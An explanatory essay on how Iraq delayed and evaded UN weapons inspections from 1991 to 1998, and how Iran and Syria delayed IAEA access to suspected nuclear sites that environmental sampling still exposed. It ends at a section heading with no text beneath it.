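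### Seventeen days outside a ministry

On 5 July 1992 UNSCOM asked to search the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad because an intelligence tip suggested that Iraq kept documents on its ballistic missiles there. Iraq refused, and the stand-off lasted 17 days. Tucker writes that Iraq backed down only after the Security Council threatened military action. When inspectors searched the building, they found no missile documents.

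Although UNSCOM had used its source's information and the Council had threatened war, that result was weak evidence of whether the tip was right. The delay of 17 days, or 408 hours, was more than three times the longest that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows between notice and inspection. Staff could have carried out the papers or destroyed them inside, or they may never have had them.

Even a delay of hours can give a site time to destroy documents. On 8 March 1996 Iraq stopped a team looking for missile components and papers from entering the Irrigation Ministry. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who went in or out. After 18 hours, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed that part of the team could search the building, where inspectors found a burning incinerator. Iraq's ambassador to the UN said that smoke comes out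 of every building, but UNSCOM's deputy chairman admitted that any incriminating documents had probably been lost.

Three days later, Iraq held the same team for 11 hours outside an underground Republican Guard barracks where a US official suspected Scud missile launchers were hidden. A delay that long does not help much with hiding a launcher if inspectors can watch every exit, but it leaves ample time to burn files. UNSCOM increasingly needed files because Iraq claimed to have destroyed the weapons themselves.

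### June 1996: special rules for sensitive sites

By 1996 UNSCOM was investigating both Iraq's weapons programmes and the people who hid evidence of them. Between 10 and 16 June a team tried to inspect six sites, mostly belonging to the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, elite forces close to Saddam Hussein. Iraq refused entry to four of them on grounds of national security, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). On 12 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1060, which demanded immediate and unrestricted access. Iraq turned the team away again the next day.

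The inspectors tried to watch two of the blocked sites from the air. According to the chief inspector's report in UNSCOM (1996), they gave Iraq the boundaries of the flight area on 13 June and heard no objection. The helicopter took off at 08:02 the next morning, and at 08:33 the Iraqi pilot on board refused to let it fly over one of the sites because it was "sensitive". By then Iraq had kept the ground team out for more than 18 hours.

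Ekeus flew to Baghdad and signed a joint statement with Aziz on 22 June. Iraq promised access to every site that UNSCOM or the IAEA wanted to inspect, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns". Ekeus also issued special procedures for sensitive sites, of which he expected very few. If Iraq declared a site sensitive, the team waited for a senior Iraqi official before sending in a small initial group, usually four inspectors.

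The rules kept the right to inspect without notice, but they now allowed a wait at the gate that had previously counted as a breach. A group of four also takes longer than a full team to search a large compound, which gives anyone still inside more time to move things between buildings. Iraq then identified the sites of three intelligence and security services and both Guard forces as sensitive. UNSCOM suspected several of these organisations of running the concealment, so the special rules covered many of the places it most wanted to inspect by surprise.

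In return, Iraq withdrew, at least on paper, its claim that it could close sites altogether. It accepted for the first time that inspectors could legitimately investigate its methods of concealment, and it handed over new declarations on its chemical and biological weapons. The chemical declaration was 440 pages long, compared with 88 in 1992.

Two days after the signing, Ekeus told reporters that he had "full confidence that this will hold" (United Nations, 1996). The agreement held for about three weeks, until Iraqi officials stopped a team on the road to a site on 16 July, saying that the route crossed "presidential areas". They stopped the team again on 18 July, and UNSCOM called off the mission. Aziz then offered to take inspectors there himself, and they visited on 21 July, five days after the first attempt, although Iraq was not entitled to any delay.

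The site belonged to the Special Republican Guard and dealt with transport and communications. Iraq acknowledged that vehicle movements nearby could have looked suspicious, but said the vehicles were carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of Scud missiles. UNSCOM asked when the pillars had moved and where they were now. A prompt search might have settled the matter on the first day.

### The presidential sites, 1997–1998

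UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq interfered with the commission's helicopters in June 1997 and blocked more sites on 21 June. When inspectors did get in, they regularly found files missing, rooms emptied and computers wiped. In the autumn Iraq kept them out of a Special Security Organization site inside a presidential area, and in November it expelled the American inspectors. In January 1998 it stopped another team after one day, objecting to the number of Americans and Britons on it.

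The dispute now centred on the "presidential sites", large compounds that contained palaces, guest houses and offices. As American and British forces gathered in the Gulf, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum of understanding with Aziz on 23 February. Iraq repeated its promise of unrestricted access and agreed to admit inspectors to eight presidential sites under special procedures. Senior diplomats appointed by Annan were to accompany them.

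Inspectors made their first visits in late March and early April and found the buildings largely empty. The memorandum covered a known list of sites, and Iraq had had more than a month since the signing to clear them, as well as the months of dispute before it. The diplomats also made it harder to arrange a quiet visit at short notice. If any of the sites had held documents or small equipment, these visits had almost no chance of finding them.

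The memorandum averted an attack and established that inspectors could enter places that Iraq had declared closed to them. They could also learn the layout of the compounds and notice later changes if Iraq let them return. But UNSCOM noted in its January 1999 report that such special rules had become "the subject of further dispute and blockage" and questioned whether they should have any role in monitoring Iraq.

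Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998. On 16 December UNSCOM's chairman withdrew the inspectors, and the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq the same day.

### How officials used the time

Refusing entry outright delayed inspectors the longest, but it was a public breach that the Security Council could condemn. Iraq therefore had reason to use excuses that were harder to challenge. If it claimed that a site was sensitive, the dispute became about what the building was for, which inspectors could not judge from outside. After June 1996, Iraq could also invoke a recognised procedure for such claims.

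Iraqi escorts could delay a team without disputing its rights. Tucker describes them blaming transport problems or bad weather, which gave their colleagues time to remove evidence. A single excuse of this kind is impossible to distinguish from a real problem, but repeated excuses at undeclared sites would be suspicious.

Iraq also objected to the inspectors themselves, which moved disputes from the inspection site to the UN in New York. At the Irrigation Ministry, it accepted only part of the team. In 1997 it expelled the American inspectors, whose country had supplied many of the weapons experts. UNSCOM had to choose between continuing without them, which would have let Iraq decide who inspected it, and suspending work, which gave Iraq time.

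These methods helped Iraq only if someone inside could dispose of the evidence. In June 1997 UNSCOM reported that Iraqis had removed material from sites while its teams were delayed. Inspectors at the front gate might miss a vehicle leaving by a back road, and neither they nor a helicopter could see a fire in a basement. Iraq could move some evidence without delaying inspectors at the gate. Ekeus said Iraq had admitted that, before August 1995, it had kept material on trucks that drove away when inspectors approached and returned after they left.

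Iraqi officials could also delay inspectors after they had entered a site. At Salman Pak, a biological weapons site, soldiers put live munitions and a radioactive source in bunkers that UNSCOM was about to inspect, so the team had to wait for specialists. When inspectors wanted to dig up a nearby field, Muslim clergymen pleaded with them for two hours, saying it was a burial ground. The inspectors went ahead and found no weapons, so that delay probably protected nothing, and the clergymen may have been sincere.

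### Iraq's objections

Some of Iraq's complaints had merit. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors unrestricted access to the country but also promised to respect Iraq's sovereignty. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concedes that this wording created at least the perception of limits on the mandate. Iraq also had a real security concern, because the institutions hiding the weapons protected Saddam Hussein and his family, which Ekeus called a dilemma. An inspector who learned how their guards moved and communicated would have information useful to anyone planning to kill him. UNSCOM's 1999 report called the friction over these institutions' sites "in some ways understandable".

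Iraq also accused UNSCOM of working for hostile governments. In September 1996 its foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States was using the inspectors to collect military intelligence. Ekeus dismissed the claim as baseless, but governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries, and the United States supplied its U-2 surveillance aircraft. UNMOVIC later acknowledged a strong perception that Washington had influenced UNSCOM. Some UNSCOM inspectors did have ties to intelligence services. A host that suspects inspectors of choosing bombing targets has a reason to delay them even if it has no weapons to hide.

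These concerns do not explain all of Iraq's conduct. Iraq had no legitimate security reason to drive calutrons away from IAEA inspectors or to train staff to lie about when it had destroyed its missile launchers. A government that feared only espionage could have let inspectors seal the exits at once and then negotiated over which rooms they could see, but Iraq resisted even where this arrangement would have protected its secrets.

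Iraq often argued that inspectors would ask for more and the sanctions would continue whatever it did. If Iraqi leaders believed this, they had little to lose by refusing again. The inspectors had learned not to trust Iraqi declarations or sites that appeared clean, and each side's suspicion gave the other more reason to hold out.

### What pictures and threats could change

Aerial pictures helped most when they reached inspectors in time to act. In June 1991 the satellite information led them to the trucks within days. The U-2 flights, which began that August, gave UNSCOM its own photographs, and in June 1996 they photographed vehicles moving at security sites near the presidential areas during the stand-offs. UNSCOM took the movements as signs of concealment, but the photographs did not show what the covered trucks carried, and no team reached them.

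UNSCOM used old photographs to expose false accounts. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998) describes how Iraq claimed to have destroyed some missile launchers in July 1991 and took UNSCOM's experts to the place. The experts marked the spots with crosses visible from above, and UNSCOM compared them with pictures taken at the time of the supposed destruction. The pictures showed that nothing had happened there. Iraq, which had told this story for six years, then changed the date to October 1991. UNSCOM could not tell from the pictures why Iraq had lied, or use them to recover any missing equipment.

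The Security Council's record is less consistent. It was united in 1991 and 1992, and Iraq backed down when military action seemed possible. Resolution 1060 was also unanimous, but Iraq refused access again the next day. UNMOVIC attributes part of the problem to growing differences among Council members, which Iraq noticed and tried to exploit. Condemnation gave Iraq little reason to allow access when a penalty was unlikely.

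Threats of force worked better, but usually too late to save the evidence at the blocked site. The threat in 1992 got inspectors into the Agriculture Ministry after 17 days, and the one in 1998 got them into the palaces after months. A quicker threat would not always have helped. If officials at the Irrigation Ministry needed two hours to burn their papers, cutting the stand-off from 18 hours to three would have saved none of the papers. A threat could still protect evidence elsewhere by making Iraq less willing to block the next visit, but the refusals of 1996 and 1997 suggest this effect wore off.

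Bombing Iraq was worse for the inspections than threatening to bomb it. After the bombing in December 1998, Iraq admitted no UN weapons inspectors for almost four years. UNMOVIC judged that Iraq resumed forbidden missile work only in that period, and that inspections had deterred it before then, even when obstructed. The inspectors were judging their own work, but Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons industries before he fled to Jordan in 1995, and other senior Iraqis also told them that inspections had been a deterrent.

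Much of that deterrence came from monitoring sites that Iraq had declared. UNSCOM's database listed more than 300 of them, some with cameras, and Tucker found the staff there generally cordial and at least superficially cooperative. The stand-offs happened at fewer places, mainly military, security and government buildings. There, the right to inspect without notice gave inspectors legal grounds to enter and a clear breach to report when Iraq refused, but it did not stop anyone from emptying the building while they waited.

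## What Iraq knew in advance about UN inspection targets

With a day's warning of which site inspectors would visit, Iraqi officials could empty a building and then let the team in without delaying it at the gate. Former inspectors and former Iraqi officials both say that Iraq obtained such warnings. The evidence is uneven, and much of it shows only that Iraqis moved things quickly once a team was on the road.

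The strongest official statement comes from UNSCOM, which wrote in a January 1999 report circulated to the Security Council that Iraq had worked "assiduously to track and predict" its inspections. According to the report, Iraq seemed to have identified some of the places and blocks of time UNSCOM had chosen for inspections, and in many instances this had eliminated the risk that inspectors would find anything forbidden. UNSCOM did not name any compromised inspection in this passage.

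In August 1995 Iraq handed over a report from Al-Atheer, a centre for developing nuclear weapons, on how its staff had carried out concealment orders in 1991. The orders required them to remove evidence, move documents to hiding places, alter buildings, invent cover stories and hold mock inspections. A site can do all this without knowing when inspectors will come, so the report does not show that Iraq knew UNSCOM's targets.

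Most of the detail about Iraq's methods comes from the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American, British and Australian team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion. Its head, Charles Duelfer, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, so he was partly investigating how Iraq had evaded his old organisation's inspections. His main witnesses were former Iraqi officials, many of them in detention. Some of these officials had done the spying, so their accounts are stronger evidence than an inspector's suspicion, but few can be checked against documents.

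Some of Iraq's early warning was official notice from the inspectors rather than foreknowledge. According to the Iraq Survey Group, UNSCOM inspectors in 1991 often gave 24 hours' notice of the sites they would inspect, so officials had time to remove material and could bring it back later.

### Microphones, escorts and informants

The Iraqi Intelligence Service (the Mukhabarat) led the surveillance. Its signals branch bugged hotel rooms, listened to inspectors' conversations and intercepted their phone calls. Officers escorting UN convoys carried equipment to monitor the inspectors' radio traffic. A former member of the branch told the Iraq Survey Group that the branch wanted to identify spies and learn which sites inspectors would visit. The Washington Times (2004), summarizing the group's report, noted that hotels were convenient places to listen because the service ran some of them.

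UNSCOM's Baghdad offices were an equally obvious place to bug, since from 1994 they were in a building that Iraq had provided. The Iraq Survey Group's summary of Iraq's surveillance methods mentions bugs in hotel rooms but not in those offices, so bugging there is only a reasonable suspicion.

Duelfer told the Washington File (2002), a US government news service, that Iraqi agencies also compiled profiles of inspectors and their expertise, monitored their travel long before they reached Iraq, and gathered intelligence on inspection planning. Former inspectors told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that Iraqi spies or informants had penetrated the UN's inspection operations in New York, Baghdad and Bahrain, where UNSCOM prepared its teams. An informant in New York would have been the most valuable, because officials there planned inspections well in advance, while a microphone in a Baghdad hotel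 might pick up a target only the night before.

Saddam Hussein's presidential secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, said that in the mid-to-late 1990s Saddam issued a decree ordering the intelligence service to recruit UNSCOM inspectors, especially Americans, by offering them favourable treatment in later business with Iraq. The service asked Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, and an Iraqi-American to concentrate on one American inspector. Mahmud was well placed to know about the order, but the order does not show that any inspector accepted.

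A former officer of the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected Saddam, said it had recruited sources on inspection teams to learn their plans. By his account, when the officer travelling with a team found out which site was next, he warned the site by walkie-talkie in a prearranged code. His colleague there could use any means necessary to keep the team out until staff had finished cleaning up.

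This system could work without an informant, since an escort might learn the target on the road. If he radioed the site 30 minutes before the team arrived and guards then held the team for an hour, the staff would have 90 minutes of warning, enough to empty a filing cabinet.

People have also suspected that governments friendly to Iraq passed on UNSCOM's plans. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), Duelfer said that Russia and France both felt threatened by secret inspections, partly because inspectors might learn about their past dealings with Iraq. That gave them a reason to want the plans, but it isn't evidence that they leaked them, and the Iraq Survey Group's summary of how Iraq learned of inspections names no foreign government as a source.

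### What Iraq could work out without a spy

UNSCOM had to tell Iraq some things in order to operate. The Special Security Organization had a unit that coordinated flight planning for UN aircraft and warned the government about their flights. It reportedly also worked with the intelligence service on a database of inspectors. UNSCOM brought in about 700 visiting experts a year for short missions, so Iraq could get clues to a team's purpose from who was on it. If a team brought drilling equipment, Iraq could infer that the target was a site where something might be buried.

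Suppose Iraqi officials thought a team might go to any of 300 sites. If the inspectors' expertise narrowed the list to 50, and the convoy took a road that led to only ten of those, Iraq could warn all ten by radio. It would not need to know which one was the target, because a false alarm causes little disruption when staff only have to hide papers.

Officials with something to hide had an even easier task, because they knew where it was and only had to decide whether the inspectors might be heading there. A secret store on a road that inspectors never used needed no protection on most days. If a convoy turned towards it, the staff had to assume it was the target, even if the inspectors were going somewhere else.

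The evidence for each channel therefore differs in strength:

| Claim | Who supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq often predicted where or when UNSCOM would inspect | UNSCOM's 1999 report | Documented as UNSCOM's official judgement, without named cases |
| Iraqi services bugged hotel rooms and intercepted calls | A former intelligence officer, in the Iraq Survey Group's report | Stated by a participant |
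| Sources on inspection teams disclosed targets | A former security officer, in the same report | Stated by a participant |
| Informants worked inside UN offices in New York and Bahrain | Former inspectors, in the Los Angeles Times | Stated by the people spied on |
| UN flight plans gave Iraq warning | Iraq Survey Group | Stated by investigators, and plausible from the flight rules |
| Friendly governments passed on targets | Nobody with specific evidence | Alleged without support |

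### The organisation behind the concealment

UNSCOM began investigating Iraq's concealment after Hussein Kamel, the former weapons chief, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Investigators first asked what a large concealment effort would need. They suspected the Military Industrial Commission, which ran the weapons factories, because the effort would need technical knowledge, and the intelligence service because it had made secret purchases abroad in the 1980s. UNSCOM soon found direct evidence of the service's role when it discovered parts for long-range missile guidance systems being imported in 1995.

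Moving the material required reliable drivers and secure radios. Aerial and satellite pictures from 1991 showed Special Republican Guard vehicles carrying equipment for making nuclear weapons, which Iraq was hiding from the IAEA. A major in the Guard said he had received missile production equipment in July 1991 and hidden it at a private villa near Baghdad until March 1992. Iraq had not declared any of this. Iraq said that ten vehicles had taken missile parts to al Alam, a remote site, in July 1991, but pictures from the time showed more than 100 vehicles there.

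UNSCOM concluded that the Special Security Organization directed the concealment. By early 1999 several sources had told it that a small committee under Mahmud made the main decisions and controlled a unit that moved and guarded the hidden items, while the security organization tracked the inspectors. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* reproduces UNSCOM's description of a "systematic, centrally controlled mechanism". The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Security Committee* describes what may be the same committee and says that more than 2,000 staff supported it. UNSCOM's account gives no staff figure, so the size of the operation is less certain than its existence.

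Former officials later confirmed much of this picture for the early 1990s. They told the Iraq Survey Group that the weapons establishments handed truckloads of technical documents to the security services in April and May 1991. A Special Republican Guard colonel kept them for a time in a safe house near the Republican Palace. Others hid some nuclear documents in a railway carriage that travelled between Baghdad and western Iraq.

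After Hussein Kamel fled, the colonel received orders to take the documents out of Baghdad. He used seven to nine trucks and burned the papers for nearly two days, until about a quarter were gone. Then someone thought of blaming Kamel. The colonel drove the rest to Kamel's chicken farm overnight, and his men had unloaded them by seven in the morning. Iraqi officials invited Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, who was about to leave the country, to see the boxes. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

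UNSCOM thought that Iraq had sorted the papers before the handover, because whole categories were missing, including military files and documents on production techniques. The colonel's story could explain the missing military files, since the collection had come from weapons factories and laboratories and might never have included any. The fire is a weaker explanation for the missing production documents, because burning a quarter of the boxes at random would have left some documents in every category.

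In this episode, Iraqi services moved several truckloads of documents across the Baghdad area in one night but took almost two days to destroy a quarter of them. This suggests that a few hours' warning was enough to move evidence that Iraq could not have destroyed in that time, which helps explain why the services kept material on trucks or in safe houses.

Iraq sometimes failed to remove evidence even with an hour's warning. In July 1998, inspectors found a document on chemical munitions at air force headquarters, although they had waited at the entrance for more than an hour and Iraq had already tried to clean up the site. Husam Muhammad Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, blamed a brigadier's laziness, and a court sent the brigadier to prison for five to ten years. Saddam then set up a committee to purge similar records from the weapons industry, which made later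 searches harder.

### Keeping targets secret

UNSCOM blamed the loss of surprise on its own security as well as Iraq's spying. It had tried secrecy from the start. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that UNSCOM refused to reveal the background of any of its 900 technicians, scientists and analysts, which made it harder for Iraq to guess a team's purpose from its members. But Iraqi officials met the inspectors in person and could add to Iraq's profiles of them on each visit.

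A target was more likely to stay secret if fewer people knew about it. Suppose that each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, carelessly or on purpose. If five people know, the chance of a leak is about 10%. If 40 know, it is about 55%. Duelfer said that in the mid-1990s UNSCOM had to limit who knew about its most sensitive inspections, for operational reasons.

Telling people the target later shortens the warning a leak can give. If 35 of the 40 learn it only two hours before the team leaves, the chance of a leak is still 55%, but a leak from any of those 35 gives Iraq only two hours' warning, plus the journey time and any delay at the gate. Until they are told, however, inspectors cannot study the building or rehearse the search.

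Decoy plans could protect a target even when someone talked. If an informant sees plans for six sites and inspectors visit only one, Iraq must clean up all six or guess which one is the target. The large blocks of airspace that UNSCOM declared for its helicopter flights worked in much the same way. Visiting several sites at once puts more strain on the concealment organisation, which needs trucks and trusted officers at each site on the same morning. Simultaneous visits also require more inspectors, most of whom must not learn the target until they set off.

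Russia and France, both on the Security Council, disliked inspections they knew little about, while governments that supplied intelligence did not want everyone on an inspection team to see it. During the 2002 negotiations over new inspections, one proposal would have let only American experts handle sensitive American intelligence. A former senior inspector told the Los Angeles Times that this would keep the intelligence from Iraqi informants, and would also let anything gathered in Iraq go straight to Washington without every team member seeing it. The rule could therefore have hidden inspection targets from Iraq and an intelligence operation from the UN.

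### Inspections meant to make Iraq move

In June 1995 UNSCOM gave the Security Council a fairly favourable report on Iraq's missile and chemical weapons. Duelfer, who objected to the report, said Aziz had promised in return to explain the biological programme. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents, and Hussein Kamel's defection in August exposed much more. Duelfer said Ekeus did not want to be fooled again.

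From early 1996 UNSCOM inspected sites of the organisations it thought were hiding evidence, and watched how they reacted. A hidden truck might have been in any of thousands of garages, but if inspectors frightened its guards into moving it, a U-2 might photograph it on the road. Iraq's foreknowledge and its delays at the gate could then work against it, because they gave the guards time to make the move that UNSCOM hoped to observe.

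Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, led several of these inspections. In a talk reported by the Washington Institute, he said that UNSCOM had shifted its focus from suspected weapons sites to the concealment itself. He said the intelligence service, the two bodies that guarded Saddam and the General Security Directorate all took part in it under the president's office. He also argued that delays made inspections futile. That is true of a search, but an inspection designed to provoke movement could be useful even if inspectors never got inside.

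The missions produced suggestive evidence, but UNSCOM's account of them lists no hidden weapons. The U-2 had photographed vehicle movements in June 1996, and in August and September 1997 UNSCOM saw convoys set off in direct reaction to its teams, this time during chemical and biological weapons inspections. A team also obtained a Special Security Organization document about biological materials and activities that could have had military uses.

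UNSCOM admitted that Iraq would block such inspections before they could find anything forbidden, but argued that the refusals were themselves evidence of non-compliance. Duelfer said UNSCOM had no choice, because it believed that Iraq was still hiding material and it needed tangible proof for the Security Council. He also acknowledged that, from Iraq's point of view, the inspectors were searching very sensitive places.

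Iraq thought the inspections were a pretext. In June 1997 Aziz complained that he and Ekeus had agreed to work through and close the missile, chemical and biological files, but that UNSCOM had resumed large-scale inspections in March based on claims from foreign intelligence services. Iraqi officials accused UNSCOM of exploiting their concern for the president's security to create repeated crises.

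The movements were real, but officials had more than weapons to hide. Two senior Special Security Organization officers told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam's son Qusay had ordered staff to hide the president's orders, war plans, personnel lists, financial data and anything about the family whenever UN teams came. Some officers took papers home and returned them afterwards. A convoy leaving one of these sites might therefore have carried evidence of weapons or only the regime's private files. Because UNSCOM could provoke these movements but could not stop the trucks, it got better evidence that the response was organised than of what Iraq was hiding.

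Ritter resigned in August 1998, complaining that the Security Council and the United States had stopped backing intrusive inspections.

### Spies among the inspectors

UNSCOM also gathered intelligence, relying on governments to tell it where to look. It wrote that without outside information it could not have understood Iraq's programmes as well as it did. Like most of its staff, Duelfer was on loan from a government, in his case from the US State Department, and one of his tasks was to link UNSCOM to Washington. An interviewer for the Yale-UN Oral History Project asked him whether "we", in his account of a meeting with an Iraqi defector, meant the Americans or UNSCOM. He replied that he had had "a divided mind on this", though the meeting had been UNSCOM's.

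Jacobs argues in *UNSCOM* that the commission was in effect a UN intelligence organisation, because it had to disarm an unwilling country. An inspectorate in that position must collect information that the host country wants to keep secret, and the governments that help it will see some of the results.

On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post, citing unnamed confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that he had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect eavesdropping intelligence, and that the United States had used this intelligence in efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The Institute for Public Accuracy, an American group that collects material for journalists, reproduces the passage.

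Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus as chairman in 1997, denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. The US government said it had helped UNSCOM get past Iraq's concealment and had not worked with it to undermine the regime. In March the Washington Post reported a more serious abuse. Citing US government employees and documents, it said American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. If the report was correct, Butler could have been sincere but mistaken about what was happening in his organisation.

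The same Iraqi services hid evidence and guarded Saddam, so even if the United States listened in on them only to help the inspectors, it might still have learned things it could use to attack him.

Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years. On 19 December 1998, as American and British bombing ended, Vice-President Taha Yasin Ramadan called it a "commission of spies" and declared its work over. An Iraqi tract, *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, claimed that inspectors had collected information on universities, schools, research centres and factories for the United States. Inspectors had good reason to visit some of these places, because a small civilian laboratory can produce biological agents. Iraq's accusation is stronger when it concerns American eavesdropping than when it treats every laboratory visit as espionage.

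The spying reports made UNSCOM's position much harder to defend. Some members of the Security Council already distrusted its American links, and in 1997 Russia had proposed giving each of the Council's five permanent members a deputy chairman. Iraq could now cite American newspapers to support a complaint that Ekeus had dismissed as baseless. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said that he could not rule out spies on his team but would order any he found to leave.

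Iraq's intelligence service remained suspicious and assigned up to five escorts to each inspector in 2002 and 2003, but it stopped intercepting the inspectors' communications because it feared they would notice.

Greater independence would also have cost the UN much more. UNSCOM's budget was only about $35 million a year because governments lent it staff and surveillance aircraft. In 1999 UNSCOM estimated that a future monitoring system would need more than $50 million a year for staff, more than $15 million for travel and running costs, and more than $10 million for transport aircraft and helicopters. That total of over $75 million excludes aerial photography, which no commercial company could then provide.

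## Delayed access to undeclared nuclear sites in Iran and Syria

Iraqi officials needed only hours to burn papers or drive away a truck. Iran and Syria have kept IAEA inspectors away from suspected nuclear sites for weeks, months or years, and in that time they demolished buildings, carted away soil and laid asphalt. Inspectors still found uranium particles at four of the five best-known sites, although one of the four had too few to support a conclusion. These traces make nuclear material much harder to hide than paper or machinery, but a violation that involves no nuclear material may leave no such traces.

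### What a cotton cloth can show

To take an environmental sample, an inspector in clean gloves wipes a ledge, pipe or door frame with a cotton cloth about ten centimetres square and seals the cloth in a bag. The inspector takes several samples from each place so that more than one laboratory can test them. The IAEA sends them to its own laboratory near Vienna and to others in member states, and the results usually take weeks or months.

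A laboratory can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition of the uranium on it, but the average can hide a few unusual grains among thousands of ordinary ones. In particle analysis, technicians pick out single grains and use a mass spectrometer to measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in each. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. A grain with 4% or 60% must have come from enriched material, and a grain with much less than 0.7% from the waste of an enrichment plant. Uranium-236, which hardly occurs in nature, shows that some of the uranium has been in a reactor. A grain's shape and chemistry can also show whether someone processed it or it came from ordinary rock.

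The method works because the particles are so small and numerous. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, so a millionth of a gram could form about 170,000 of them. Cleaners who removed 99.9% of them would leave about 170 behind.

However, a uranium particle does not show how much uranium was at a site, and laboratories can rarely tell when a single grain arrived. It may have come in on second-hand equipment from another country. Sampling also reveals little at a plant that handles uranium legally, unless the grains differ from what the operator has declared, as they did at Fordow in 2023. Neither computer modelling of a bomb nor an explosive test that uses a different metal leaves any uranium behind.

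### Five sites

Access dates are clear for four of the sites. The date of the IAEA's request for access to Turquzabad, a warehouse district near Tehran, is not public, but Israel's prime minister named the place in a speech in September 2018.

| Site | Access requested | Access granted | Changes at the site | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | February 2003 | Partial in March 2003, sampling in August | Extensive rebuilding of the workshop between visits | Particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium |
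| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | June 2004 | Late June 2004 | Buildings razed and soil removed before the request | No nuclear material in soil or plants |
| Parchin military complex, near Tehran | January 2012 | September 2015 | Buildings demolished, soil scraped, ground asphalted | Two particles of processed natural uranium, too few for a conclusion |
| Turquzabad, near Tehran | Not public | February 2019 | Containers removed, ground scraped | Processed natural uranium, and a few particles with altered isotopes |
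| Dair Alzour, Syria | May 2008 | June 2008 | Ruins cleared after an Israeli air strike, new building put up | Many particles of processed natural uranium |

Iran said it had made centrifuge parts at Kalaye Electric but had never used nuclear material there. It said the rebuilding was to convert a store into a laboratory. After the sample results came back, Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. It said the highly enriched particles had come in on imported parts, and the IAEA later found that the evidence mostly supported this. The samples exposed Iran's lie about the tests, but the first results might also have led a reader to conclude, probably wrongly, that Iran was making bomb-grade uranium there.

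Iran said it had cleared Lavisan-Shian because the defence ministry had to return the land to the city of Tehran. The IAEA warned that the demolition would have made uranium in the soil very difficult to detect, so the clean samples were weak evidence that no one had worked with uranium there. As a hypothetical example, sampling might find uranium 90% of the time at an untouched site where someone had worked with it, but only half the time after demolition. An analyst who thought such work 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 9% after a clean result at the untouched site, but only to 33% after a clean result at the razed site.

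At Parchin, the IAEA suspected that Iran had used a large steel chamber to test explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives and that later work at the site was ordinary construction, such as road repairs. When inspectors finally entered, the chamber was not there. The IAEA reported in December 2015 that what it had seen did not support Iran's account of the building, and that the work had seriously undermined its ability to verify effectively. If Iran had tested explosives without uranium, better sampling would not have helped.

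Iran denied any nuclear activity at Turquzabad and later suggested that a third party might have contaminated the site as sabotage. The IAEA did not find this credible. It had satellite images of containers leaving in 2018 but could not establish where they had gone. Particles in the soil could show that uranium had been present, but not how much Iran had removed.

Syria said that the building at Dair Alzour was a military site with no nuclear purpose and that the uranium found there came from the Israeli missiles that destroyed it. Some munitions contain depleted uranium, but the particles at the site were natural uranium, and the IAEA judged from their isotopes, chemistry and shape that missiles were an unlikely source. In 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor, based also on pictures taken before the attack and the site's connection to a supply of cooling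 water. Traces lasted even longer at a related site, where the IAEA reported in 2025 that it had found processed natural uranium in samples taken the year before, about 17 years after the strike.

### When the clean-up happened

At Lavisan-Shian, Turquzabad and Dair Alzour, most of the clean-up came before the IAEA asked to visit. Iran had razed Lavisan-Shian by the spring of 2004, and inspectors arrived within weeks of their request. Iran removed the containers from Turquzabad months after Israeli agents stole its nuclear archive from another warehouse, a theft that must have alerted it that its storage sites were at risk. A shorter notice period would not have preserved any evidence at these three sites, but it could have helped at Kalaye and Parchin, where Iran rebuilt while the IAEA was waiting for access.

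The IAEA also had no right of complementary access at three of the five sites. The Additional Protocol grants that right, but Iran did not apply it when the IAEA requested access to Kalaye and Parchin, and Syria was not bound by it during these inspections. The IAEA could press for a visit, but a state that refused was not breaking a 24-hour rule.

The IAEA did not always get quick access even when it had the right to it. In January 2020, while Iran was applying the protocol, the agency asked to visit two further undeclared locations. Iran agreed only on 26 August, about seven months later. The research organisation Crisis Group records that inspectors then took environmental samples at one site and planned to visit the other in September. Samples from both sites contained processed uranium. Iran later attributed depleted uranium particles at one site, Marivan, to equipment from an old mining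 operation, which the IAEA accepted as possible.

These investigations took a long time. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recounts that the IAEA examined Iran's covert work from 2002 to 2015 and opened a new investigation in 2019. The IAEA's report of May 2025 covered Lavisan-Shian, Turquzabad and the two sites from 2020. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* treats that report as clear evidence that Iran had broken its obligations, but not as evidence of a current secret programme. Old particles can support a finding of past violations long after the event, but they reveal little about whether a secret programme exists now, because that depends on what Iran is doing at places inspectors have not found.

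### How the 2015 agreement arrived at 24 days

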